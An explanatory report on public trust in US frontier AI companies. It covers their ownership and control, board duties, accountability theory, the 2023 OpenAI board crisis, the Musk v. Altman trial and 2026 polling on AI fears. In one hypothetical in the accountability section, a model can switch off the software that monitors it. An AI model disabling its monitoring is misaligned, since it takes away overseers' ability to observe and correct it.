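# Public trust in AI companies and whether Americans can hold their leaders accountable

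## Who runs the leading AI companies, and what would it mean to hold them accountable?

Public trust in AI companies is the confidence people have in the businesses that build artificial intelligence and in those who run them. In the United States, the subject mainly concerns a handful of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can write, program, answer questions and carry out long tasks. The best known of the companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their executives decide what to build, how to test it and when to release it, and most Americans tell pollsters that they have little trust in these executives. What the public can do about that depends on who controls each company and who can hold its leaders accountable.

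### The companies and their leaders

OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Sam Altman is its chief executive. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, ultimately controls it. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time, although it held only 26% of the shares when the current arrangement began in October 2025. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and other investors, along with current and former employees, held the rest.

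Control of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is split between its founders and a trust. Dario Amodei is chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company first sold shares to the public in November, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. The seven co-founders jointly hold 50.1% of the vote on most other matters put to shareholders. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

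Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both Google and its parent company, Alphabet, but Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control the shareholder vote. They have about 52% of the votes while owning less than 11% of the company, according to *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a shareholder proposal on the website of PRI, a network of investors. There is a similar arrangement at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, where Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, holds a majority of the votes.

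Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and his rocket company SpaceX acquired it in February 2026. SpaceX told prospective investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Musk, its chief executive and chairman, would control the outcome of shareholder votes, including the election of the board. He held 85.1% of the votes before SpaceX listed its shares in June, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). The listing barely changed his share, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put at 84% in late November.

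Page, Brin, Zuckerberg and Musk all rely on multi-class shares, which carry unequal votes and so let a small group control a company that others mostly own. At SpaceX, for instance, shares in Musk's class carry ten votes each, compared with one for the class on sale to the public. The structure predates AI companies and has become more common. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of all companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10% over the previous 45 years.

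### Boards, chief executives and legal duties

Corporate governance is the set of rules that determine who controls a company, who chooses its directors and who can remove its chief executive. In an ordinary American corporation, the shareholders elect a board of directors. The board hires the chief executive, can dismiss them and approves the largest decisions. The chief executive runs the business from day to day and usually also sits on the board that supervises them. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) lists ten board nominees for the company's annual meeting in June, including Pichai, Page and Brin.

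Directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders, but not to customers or the public. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before making a decision, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own. A bad outcome does not prove a breach, because American courts are reluctant to second-guess business decisions that directors made honestly and on good information.

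OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a less common type of for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic says its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

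The balancing requirement gives directors a lot of discretion. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's plans to restructure, objected to this before the final deal. OpenAI's earlier operating agreement had placed its mission above any obligation to make a profit, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation need not rank the mission above investors. The final deal partly met this objection by giving the Foundation, according to Not For Private Gain, approval rights over safety decisions and the power to halt the release of a model. But the legal form alone gives the public very little recourse, because Delaware's corporation statute, which governs both companies, lets only shareholders with a minimum stake sue over how directors strike the balance.

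A nonprofit parent is a charity that controls a for-profit business. Its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose, and because it has no shareholders to complain if they neglect that purpose, the state attorney general is responsible for enforcing it. At OpenAI, the charity (the OpenAI Foundation) and the business have nearly the same directors. The *OpenAI Report Card*, critics' assessment of the company's first year under its new structure, counts only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who do not also sit on the company's board. The other nine are supposed to judge, as directors of the charity, decisions they approved as directors of the business. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, thinks the structure offers stronger protection than earlier proposals did. But she told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that for people in this position it is "hard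 not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

None of this settles who makes the decisions that worry people most, such as whether to release a powerful model that might be dangerous. At OpenAI, Stokel-Walker explains, an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, then Altman or someone designated in his place decides, though the Foundation's safety committee can intervene. It is less clear who decides at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit rule that such a decision must go to the board.

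### What accountability means

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration professor Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning whoever is entitled to an account, such as a parliament, court, auditor or superior. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wanted a definition that an observer could check, whereas in everyday speech "accountable" is mostly a compliment, close to "responsible" or "honest."

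Bovens had the institutions of the European Union in mind, but the definition also fits a company, with the chief executive as the actor and the board as the forum. The word "must" is essential, because someone who is free to give whatever account they please, to nobody in particular, is doing public relations. Bovens distinguishes transparency from accountability for a similar reason. Published documents give a forum information it can use, but publication does not ensure that anyone with standing will examine them and demand answers.

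Scholars disagree more about whether accountability requires consequences. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens disagrees, because he thinks the possibility of a penalty is what separates being held to account from merely passing on information. The penalty need not actually follow, and it need not be a legal one. Fines, forced resignations, vetoes and ruined reputations all count. The forum need not impose the penalty itself. For example, an ombudsman who exposes mismanagement often has no power to punish and relies on a parliament that does.

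Suppose that in March a company's engineers discover that one of its models can switch off the software meant to monitor it. The company says nothing until September, when it describes the problem in a blog post. The public gets the information six months late, at a time the company chose. If reporters ask when the chief executive found out, he or she can decline to answer. If nobody outside the company can fine it, suspend the model or remove anyone over the delay, accountability is incomplete because the delay has no consequences. That probably helps explain why the company waited, since its executives had little to lose by doing so.

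It makes little sense to ask whether an AI company's leader is accountable without also asking to whom. Suppose a law had required a report within fifteen days and allowed the attorney general to seek a fine. The company would have been accountable to the attorney general, even if no fine followed. Or suppose there was no such law, but the board learned of the failure in March, questioned the chief executive closely and had the power to dismiss them. The chief executive would then have been accountable to the board, even though the public knew nothing.

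It also matters who bears the penalty. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands," in which so many people contribute to what a large organization does that outsiders struggle to say who should answer for it. Courts often get around this by holding the organization itself liable, but then shareholders bear the cost of a fine, and the executive who made the decision may keep both job and salary. The alternative is to hold the chief executive answerable for everything their subordinates do, which is somewhat unfair if the chief executive really did not know.

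### Who could impose consequences

Seven groups have some means of making an AI company's leader pay a price. The public's place differs from one to the next.

| Group | What it can do | Where the general public stands |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | Question, overrule or dismiss the chief executive | Outside, with no say in who they are |
| Shareholders | Elect directors, sue, sell their shares | Can buy shares in listed companies, but founders hold most of the votes |
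| Courts | Order damages, penalties or changes in conduct | Can sue over their own injuries; otherwise rely on officials such as attorneys general |
| Employees | Object, refuse work, resign, speak out | Outside |
| Customers | Cancel, or switch to a competitor | Inside, as users of the products |
| Lawmakers | Hold hearings, compel testimony, write rules and penalties | Elect them |
| Voters | Replace lawmakers and, in most states, the attorney general | Inside |

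Most adults belong to two of these groups, customers and voters, and neither can remove a chief executive. Customers can reduce a company's income, and voters can choose officials who may then investigate, sue or legislate. Anyone with a brokerage account can now also become a shareholder in Anthropic or SpaceX, but Anthropic warned in its filing, Lichtenberg reports, that holders of its public shares will generally be unable to affect the result of any vote.

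The public has the least influence over the groups with the most direct power, especially directors. Even these groups may find their legal rights hard to use. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days after employees revolted and investors applied pressure.

These groups also judge by different standards, which Bovens calls the "problem of many eyes." A shareholder may ask whether a risky release made money, a court whether it broke the law, and an engineer whether it met professional standards. A leader can therefore satisfy one group completely while failing another.

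All of them need information, and the companies have much more of it than outsiders do. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed because companies do not have to make very much public. They have to disclose somewhat more when they sell shares to the public. Securities law obliged SpaceX and Anthropic to describe in detail who controls them, and OpenAI will have to do the same if it lists its shares in 2027, as Parekh expects. But those disclosures are meant to help investors price a stock, so a safety failure that poses no material risk to the business may never appear in them.

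### Distrust of AI, of the companies and of their leaders

People who say they do not trust AI may mean several things, which pollsters ask about separately. One is distrust of the technology, meaning doubt that a chatbot's answers are correct or fear of what AI will do to jobs, elections or children. People can distrust AI in this way and still use it heavily. SpaceX's prospectus cites a December 2025 YouGov survey titled "Most Americans Use AI but Still Don't Trust It" as one of the sources for its market estimates.

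Distrust of AI companies is a judgment about the organizations and their motives. Someone may think a product is excellent and still expect the company that makes it to misuse personal data, hide accidents or put profit ahead of safety. Pollsters usually ask how much confidence people have in AI companies, or in technology companies generally, to act responsibly.

Distrust of AI companies' leaders is doubt about the honesty and motives of particular people. Pollsters measure it by asking for opinions of Altman, Musk or Zuckerberg by name, or of "the people who run AI companies" as a group. The two wordings can give different results because many respondents have no opinion of less famous executives, and opinions of very famous ones may depend more on politics or social media than on AI.

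The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better testing might ease doubts about a product without changing opinions of its maker. A new chief executive might reassure people who distrusted the old one, but not those who think any company competing for the same customers and investors would behave the same way. Structures meant to reduce the need to trust individuals can still depend on that trust. Frazier, the Texas legal scholar, told Stokel-Walker that Anthropic's reliance on five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

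## What did the fight for control of OpenAI reveal?

Sam Altman has survived two serious attempts to remove him from OpenAI. The board dismissed him in November 2023 and took him back within five days. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, later asked a federal court to remove Altman from the board, and lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late. The two disputes made public much testimony and private correspondence about how OpenAI's leaders treated one another. They also showed that the legal power to dismiss a leader may have little effect when employees and investors oppose its use.

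### A nonprofit and its founders

Musk, Altman and nine others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI more capable than people, would benefit all of humanity. According to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*, the founders presented OpenAI as an alternative to Google DeepMind because they feared a single technology giant would monopolize AGI. Musk gave the nonprofit $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), or around $45 million, according to Fortune (2025).

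Musk and Altman, two of OpenAI's founders, soon disagreed about which of them should be chief executive. In 2017, Axios reports, OpenAI executives feared that Musk "could become a dictator." They wrote to him under the heading "honest thoughts," and he replied that he had had enough. In early 2018 he proposed taking control, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. The other founders refused, and he left the board that February. He publicly cited a possible conflict with Tesla's own work on AI.

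This early quarrel became important in court eight years later. Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit origins, but he had been willing to consider a for-profit OpenAI when he expected to control it.

OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise capital, and Microsoft began investing that year. The nonprofit's board kept control of the whole organization. Investors could earn a capped return but could not vote for directors, and the independent directors held no shares. The design was supposed to let the board put the mission ahead of profit if the two conflicted. By early 2024 Microsoft had invested $13 billion (Gerut, 2024, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*) and still had no vote.

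### Five days in November 2023

Three directors left the board during 2023, leaving six. Two of those six were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chairman. The others were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority of directors, in this case four, to remove any other director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting.

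Those four dismissed Altman on Friday, November 17, with only minutes' notice. OpenAI (2023) announced that, after a "deliberative review process," the board had concluded that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board." The board said this had hindered it in carrying out its responsibilities and that it no longer had confidence in his leadership. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay as an employee, but he resigned the same day.

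The directors accused Altman of misleading them but gave employees, investors and the public no example of what he had concealed or misstated. An internal memo told staff that "malfeasance" was not the reason for his firing, which made it even harder for them to work out what he had supposedly done.

Altman and his allies began working for his return almost immediately. Microsoft, which had received little notice of the dismissal, pressed for it, as did the investment firm Thrive Capital. According to trial documents reported by Axios, Altman sent texts pleading to attend board meetings, and the directors turned him down. OpenAI also discussed a merger with Anthropic during these days, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined.

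By Sunday, Murati, who had replaced Altman as chief executive, was trying to rehire him. The board instead appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming service Twitch, as OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Microsoft responded by offering Altman and Brockman a new AI research team of their own. On Monday, 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. The signers included Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman. Fortune (2023) reported that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

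The two sides reached an agreement late on Tuesday, November 21. Altman returned as chief executive and Murati went back to her old post. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chairman, along with Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Microsoft gained an observer who could attend meetings but not vote. As concessions, Altman accepted that neither he nor Brockman would get his board seat back and agreed to an independent review of what had happened.

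In a message to staff that OpenAI published, Altman thanked Toner and McCauley for their efforts to reach a solution. He said the company had not lost a single employee or customer. He also thanked Microsoft's executives, who had been ready to "welcome all of us" if he had been unable to return.

### Why the dismissal did not last

The directors had the legal right to refuse. No shareholder could vote them out, and the bylaws did not require them to consult Microsoft or anyone else. But they could not make people work for them. Most of OpenAI's value lay in the knowledge of a few hundred researchers and engineers, and Microsoft had offered to hire them. If the staff had left, the directors would have kept control of a charity with almost nobody to build its models. OpenAI also relied on Microsoft, its main investor, for money and computing power, so it would have been in serious trouble if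 Microsoft had hired its leaders.

Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. Thrive was leading a purchase of shares, including theirs, that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the turmoil put the sale at risk. The letter shows that the directors could no longer run the company, but it is weaker evidence of what the signatories thought of Altman's honesty. Some surely admired him, but others may have wanted to protect their savings or their project, and Toner later said that many had feared retaliation if they did not support him. Sutskever signed even though he had helped to make the charge against Altman, which is a good reason not to read the letter as a verdict on that charge.

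The directors also handled the dismissal badly. WilmerHale, the law firm that later reviewed the events, found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without notifying key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. They had not expected the dismissal to destabilize the company. Their secrecy was understandable, because Altman organized staff and investors within hours of losing his job and might have done so before the vote if he had had a week's warning. But secrecy also left the directors without a reliable successor, an agreement with Microsoft or an explanation that employees could weigh against their loyalty to him. It is hard to say whether a better-prepared board would have prevailed.

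The board fits Bovens's definition of a forum almost perfectly. It could question Altman, judge him and impose a penalty, and it fired him. People with no formal role in that decision then reversed it, and most of the directors who made it lost their seats.

### The outside review

Taylor and Summers, the two new directors, chose WilmerHale and oversaw its work. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI released a summary of their conclusions. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" in dismissing Altman and that its public statement had accurately described its reasons, but also that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or what it had told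 investors and customers.

Altman rejoined the board, and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo joined as new members. OpenAI strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and opened an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. According to OODAloop (2024), Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith and that the matter was "simply a breakdown in trust."

The summary does not explain what caused the breakdown, as Gerut pointed out at the time. OpenAI never published a full report. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that many employees and executives had expected one, and that people involved disagreed about whether the new directors had received a detailed oral briefing. The review was independent of Altman, but the directors who commissioned it had joined as part of the deal that restored him, and they decided how much the public would learn. The finding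 that his conduct "did not mandate removal" is also narrow, because a board may lose confidence in a chief executive over conduct that does not force it to remove him.

In May 2024, Toner said that Altman had failed to tell the board about ChatGPT before its release, had not disclosed that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said that two executives had described "psychological abuse" by Altman and supplied screenshots as evidence of lying. The New Yorker later described a dossier of about 70 pages that Sutskever and others had compiled for the directors. It alleged a consistent pattern of lying, particularly about safety.

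OpenAI answered these charges by pointing to the review. Outside lawyers had seen the evidence, and the new board had unanimously expressed full confidence in Altman. Toner's account does not flatly contradict WilmerHale's finding on safety, because directors might have had no particular worry about a product and still have concluded that they could not rely on what Altman told them about it. But her account was based on her own recollections, she had lost her board seat in the dispute, and outsiders cannot tell how serious the episodes were without the underlying documents.

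### Safety staff leave, and the terms they had to sign

Sutskever left OpenAI altogether in May 2024, as did Jan Leike. The two had led a team working on how people could keep control of AI systems more capable than they are. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

OpenAI then disbanded the team. Within weeks it announced a Safety and Security Committee with Altman in a leading role (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). This was an odd response to the complaint, since the chief executive would help supervise his own decisions. Altman left the committee that September, when OpenAI made it independent.

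The departures drew attention to OpenAI's practice of asking people who resigned to promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing vested equity, or shares they had already earned, which for a long-serving employee could be worth far more than a salary. The terms mattered beyond these employees because former staff are among the few people who know how a company handles safety and no longer depend on it for a job.

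After the journalist Kelsey Piper reported the terms in Vox, Altman said he had not known about the threat to equity, should have known, and was embarrassed. He also said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published corporate documents, signed by Altman, that gave the company the power to cancel equity. His signature made his explanation harder to accept, though it does not prove that he read every clause. OpenAI later released former employees from the promise. Twelve former employees raised the matter again in April 2025, when they asked to be heard in Musk's lawsuit. One called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew.

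### The plan to restructure

By then the main argument was about the nonprofit's control of the business. In late 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, in which the nonprofit would hold shares but no longer be in charge. The company said it needed far more capital than it had imagined and that investors wanted ordinary shares.

Musk had already sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024 and in federal court that August. In November he asked the federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to block the conversion while the case went on. She refused in March 2025 but offered an early trial. Fortune reported that the case would depend on whether Musk had made a binding agreement with his co-founders when he gave the money.

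Musk also tried to buy back into OpenAI. In February 2025 he led a group of investors that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, but OpenAI's board rejected the bid. OpenAI countersued in April, alleging that Musk, who had founded the competitor xAI in 2023, was trying to slow OpenAI down for his own benefit.

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI dropped the most disputed part of the plan and said that the nonprofit would remain in control. Musk did not think the change was enough, and his lawyer said the same day that the suit would continue. OpenAI completed the revised restructuring in October, after accepting conditions from the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

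### What Musk asked the court to do

The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust. When someone gives money for a specific charitable purpose, the law can bind the recipients to that purpose, and Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had accepted his donations on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit working for the public. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) explains that Musk had to show both that their communications had created such a trust and that the restructuring had violated it. He also accused the two men of unjust enrichment, or gaining wealth they could not fairly keep, and Microsoft of aiding the breach.

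Musk told the jury, "It's not OK to steal a charity." Altman testified that he found that description hard to understand, according to IBTimes UK's *Jury Throws Out Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit in Under Two Hours*. OpenAI argued that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, that Musk had known about its plans, and that he sued because he could not have sole control.

Musk changed the remedies he sought shortly before the trial. In January he had asked for only one, which OpenAI (2026) described in a court filing as more than $100 billion, payable by the nonprofit to Musk himself. This request was awkward because he was accusing others of robbing the same charity. In April he asked the court to direct any money to OpenAI's charitable arm, remove Altman from the board, and undo the for-profit structure. OpenAI objected that he had given up the only remedy he had sought until then and could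 not replace it "on the eve of trial with extravagant new remedies." Goldman reports that the amount had reached $150 billion by the time of the verdict.

### Testimony about Altman and about Musk

Musk's lawyers spent much of their time on Altman's honesty. Toner and McCauley testified about their decision to dismiss him. Murati, who served as interim chief executive and then went back to working for Altman, said in recorded testimony that she had worried about him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person." Steven Molo, Musk's lead trial lawyer, asked jurors in his closing argument to imagine crossing a bridge built on "Sam Altman's version of the truth."

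Murati's evidence probably counts for more than most. She knew Altman's management at first hand and had supported his return in 2023, so she is hard to dismiss as a defeated opponent. But being inconsistent with colleagues is different from deceiving a donor, which Musk had to prove. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) judged that Altman had "hardly emerged unscathed," even though he won.

Brockman told the jury that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Musk's side treated this as the enrichment at the center of the case. The stake does not by itself show wrongdoing, because early employees of any company whose value reaches $852 billion become very rich. But OpenAI began as a charity, and few people join a charity expecting to make that much money.

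OpenAI's lawyers in turn questioned Musk's motives. Altman said he had been uneasy about Musk's attempts to gain more control, because the founders did not think any one person should control AGI, however good their intentions. He also said he had once respected Musk greatly and felt that Musk had "abandoned us." Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that Musk had never told him that Microsoft's investments broke any commitment. Under cross-examination, Musk conceded that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train its own chatbot, Grok. He called this method, known as distillation, general practice among AI companies.

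The founders' original worry about concentrated power applied to both men. Musk had sought control of OpenAI and failed, and by 2026 he had firm control of a rival. Altman, who invoked the danger of one-person control on the witness stand, had outlasted a board that tried to control him. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks, told Axios that the motive all along had been power rather than "love of humanity." That is a harsh reading, and a person can be ambitious and still sincerely care about the mission. But the correspondence makes it hard to accept the founders' public statements as a full account of their motives.

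Much of what worries the public about AI never came before the jury. When Musk's side called the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled that the risk of AI causing human extinction was outside the scope of the trial. She remarked that the "entire trial is a giant irony" on the last day of testimony, as the lawyers accused each other's witnesses of inaccuracy.

### A verdict about dates

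On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors took two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the judge could have reached a different conclusion, but she immediately adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot.

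A statute of limitations sets a deadline for suing, so that defendants do not have to answer for events long after memories and records have faded. Musk had three years, usually counted from when a person knows, or reasonably should know, of the alleged wrong. He filed his federal suit in August 2024, so the critical date was around the middle of 2021. OpenAI had created its for-profit arm and taken Microsoft's money about two years before that. Altman and the other co-founders said that Musk had known their plans all along, PBS reported after the verdict, and the timing of these public events supported their claim.

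The verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) published, shows that jurors answered only the questions about the deadline. They did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman had broken it, or whether the two men had enriched themselves unfairly. No one ruled on whether Altman was honest with his board. Ray Seilie, a trial lawyer, told Axios that the case also left open the central legal question of how freely a nonprofit may restructure after making commitments to donors and the public.

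Both sides have reasons to overstate the result. Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly stolen a charity and that "the only question is WHEN they did it," but no court has found that they did. OpenAI won, which is useful to a company preparing to sell shares to the public, but no jury examined and rejected the charge that it betrayed its mission.

Musk called the ruling a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he argued that letting it stand would create a precedent "to loot charities." His prospects look poor because, as the judge noted, when the deadline passed is a question of fact, and appeals courts are reluctant to overturn factual findings. No appeal ruling had emerged by early December 2026. Even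 if Musk won, the lower court would probably have to hold more proceedings before anyone could order Altman's removal.

In a separate case, Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolize the market for AI chatbots. Apple settled in September 2026, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), and a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, is due to hear the claims against OpenAI in March 2027. That case concerns competition, so it will not decide whether OpenAI's leaders kept their promises to the charity.

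## What do Americans fear AI will do to society?

Most Americans say they are concerned that AI could cause human extinction, a risk that Judge Gonzalez Rogers kept out of Musk's trial against OpenAI. They also worry about more ordinary harms, such as lost jobs, higher electricity bills and fake news. In national surveys in 2026, the share of people with a negative view of AI ranged from about four in ten to three in four. In nearly all of these surveys, more people had a negative view than a positive one.

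### Concern and excitement since 2021

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organization, has asked a panel of adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel. They can say that they are more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The panel is probability-based, meaning Pew picks people at random, mostly by mailing addresses, and does not accept volunteers.

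In June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 50% in June 2025 and 37% in November 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). Only 9% were more excited than concerned, half the share in 2021. The 2026 survey covered 3,488 adults and had a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

Almost all of the increase came in less than a year. The concerned share rose from 38% in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, to 52% the following summer, and it has barely changed since. A change in Pew's wording cannot explain the jump, because the December 2022 survey already used the current wording. The earlier wording, last used in 2021, described AI as computer programs that learn tasks people typically do.

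The total has held steady since 2023, but concern has changed considerably within age groups. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 55% of adults under 30 are now more concerned than excited, up from 42% in 2023 and a majority for the first time. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern fell from 59% to 47% over the same period. Young adults used to be the least worried about AI, and now only people over 65 are more worried.

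Democrats are also now more concerned about AI than Republicans, a reversal of the earlier pattern. Pew Research Center (2025) found that concern among Democrats rose from 31% in 2021 to 51% in 2025, while concern among Republicans fell nine points between 2023 and 2025. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), which compares five probability-based polls, reports concern at 56% among Democrats and 49% among Republicans by June 2026. Only about one in ten people in either party were more excited than concerned, so the parties differ much less on AI than on most political subjects.

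### Whether AI is moving too fast

The AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults from its random panel on September 24–28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too quickly" (76% to 54%).

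That poll followed several weeks of public warnings from people in the industry, but the warnings probably did not create the feeling. In February, 63% of the 5,119 adults in another Pew survey had already said that AI was advancing too quickly, and only 2% said too slowly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

More Americans want AI companies to slow down than to stop. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. 47% wanted the companies to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. According to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News poll the same month also found that Americans want to slow AI's development but not stop it.

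### What people expect AI to damage

The most detailed breakdown of these fears comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, which asked a random panel what "type of impact" AI would have on 13 areas of life over the next ten years. It put some of the questions to 1,330 adults in February and March and others to 1,320 adults, mostly the same people, in June and July. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives these shares of people who expected a negative effect:

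| Area | All adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 65+ | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | 69% | 72% | 64% | 74% | 65% |
| Children's safety online | 61% | 66% | 57% | 66% | 57% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 69% | 50% | 66% | 50% |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 51% | 63% | 43% | 57% | 45% |
| Environment | 48% | 67% | 35% | 58% | 37% |
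| Mental health (spring) | 48% | 53% | 41% | 52% | 46% |
| Household utility costs (spring) | 38% | 53% | 25% | 45% | 31% |
| Medical research (spring) | 16% | 25% | 9% | 17% | 13% |

The summer survey included only 213 people in the youngest group, so that group's figures could be off by about nine points either way. The 32-point gap between the youngest and oldest adults on the environment is still far too large to be explained by sampling error. All age groups are about equally worried about privacy and children's safety. Medicine is the major exception to the general pessimism, with 57% expecting AI to help medical research and only 16% expecting it to do harm.

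**Jobs.** McClain and Park report that 71% of adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and only 5% expect more. Gallup asked 3,270 members of its random panel about the next ten years on May 4–11. Its report, *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), found that 79% expected fewer jobs, up from 73% a year earlier. The share rose fastest among adults under 30, from 62% to 75% over that year.

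Americans are much less worried about their own jobs than about jobs overall. An earlier Quinnipiac University poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), surveyed 1,397 adults by telephone on March 19–23. Seventy percent thought AI would reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own jobs obsolete, up from 21% in April 2025. In the spring Annenberg survey, 44% of adults aged 30 to 49 worried that AI could cost them their job or some of their hours, compared with 29% of all adults.

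**Misinformation.** According to the Annenberg figures, about half of adults expect AI to make online news and information less accurate. In early October polling, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 72% were concerned about fake content flooding the internet, including political advertisements. Of the dangers it asked about, only cyberattacks and similar misuse by "bad actors" worried more people, at 75%.

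Some of this concern comes from experience. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 28% of adults said they had shared a video and later found out it was AI-generated. The true share must be higher, because people who never found out could not report it. Yet 56% were confident they could tell a real recording from a fake.

**Children.** Six in ten adults expect AI to make children less safe online, while 11% expect it to make them safer. In a March Quinnipiac University poll, 64% said AI would do more harm than good in education, up from 54% eleven months earlier. Only 40% expected a negative effect on education in Annenberg's survey, partly because respondents could also say that the good and bad effects would be equal, and a quarter did.

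### Electricity and data centers

AI companies train and run their models in data centers, large buildings full of computers that use a lot of electricity and, often, water. For many people, these buildings are the first visible effect of AI where they live. Quinnipiac found in March that 65% of adults opposed building one in their community and 24% supported it. Given three possible reasons, 72% of opponents chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise.

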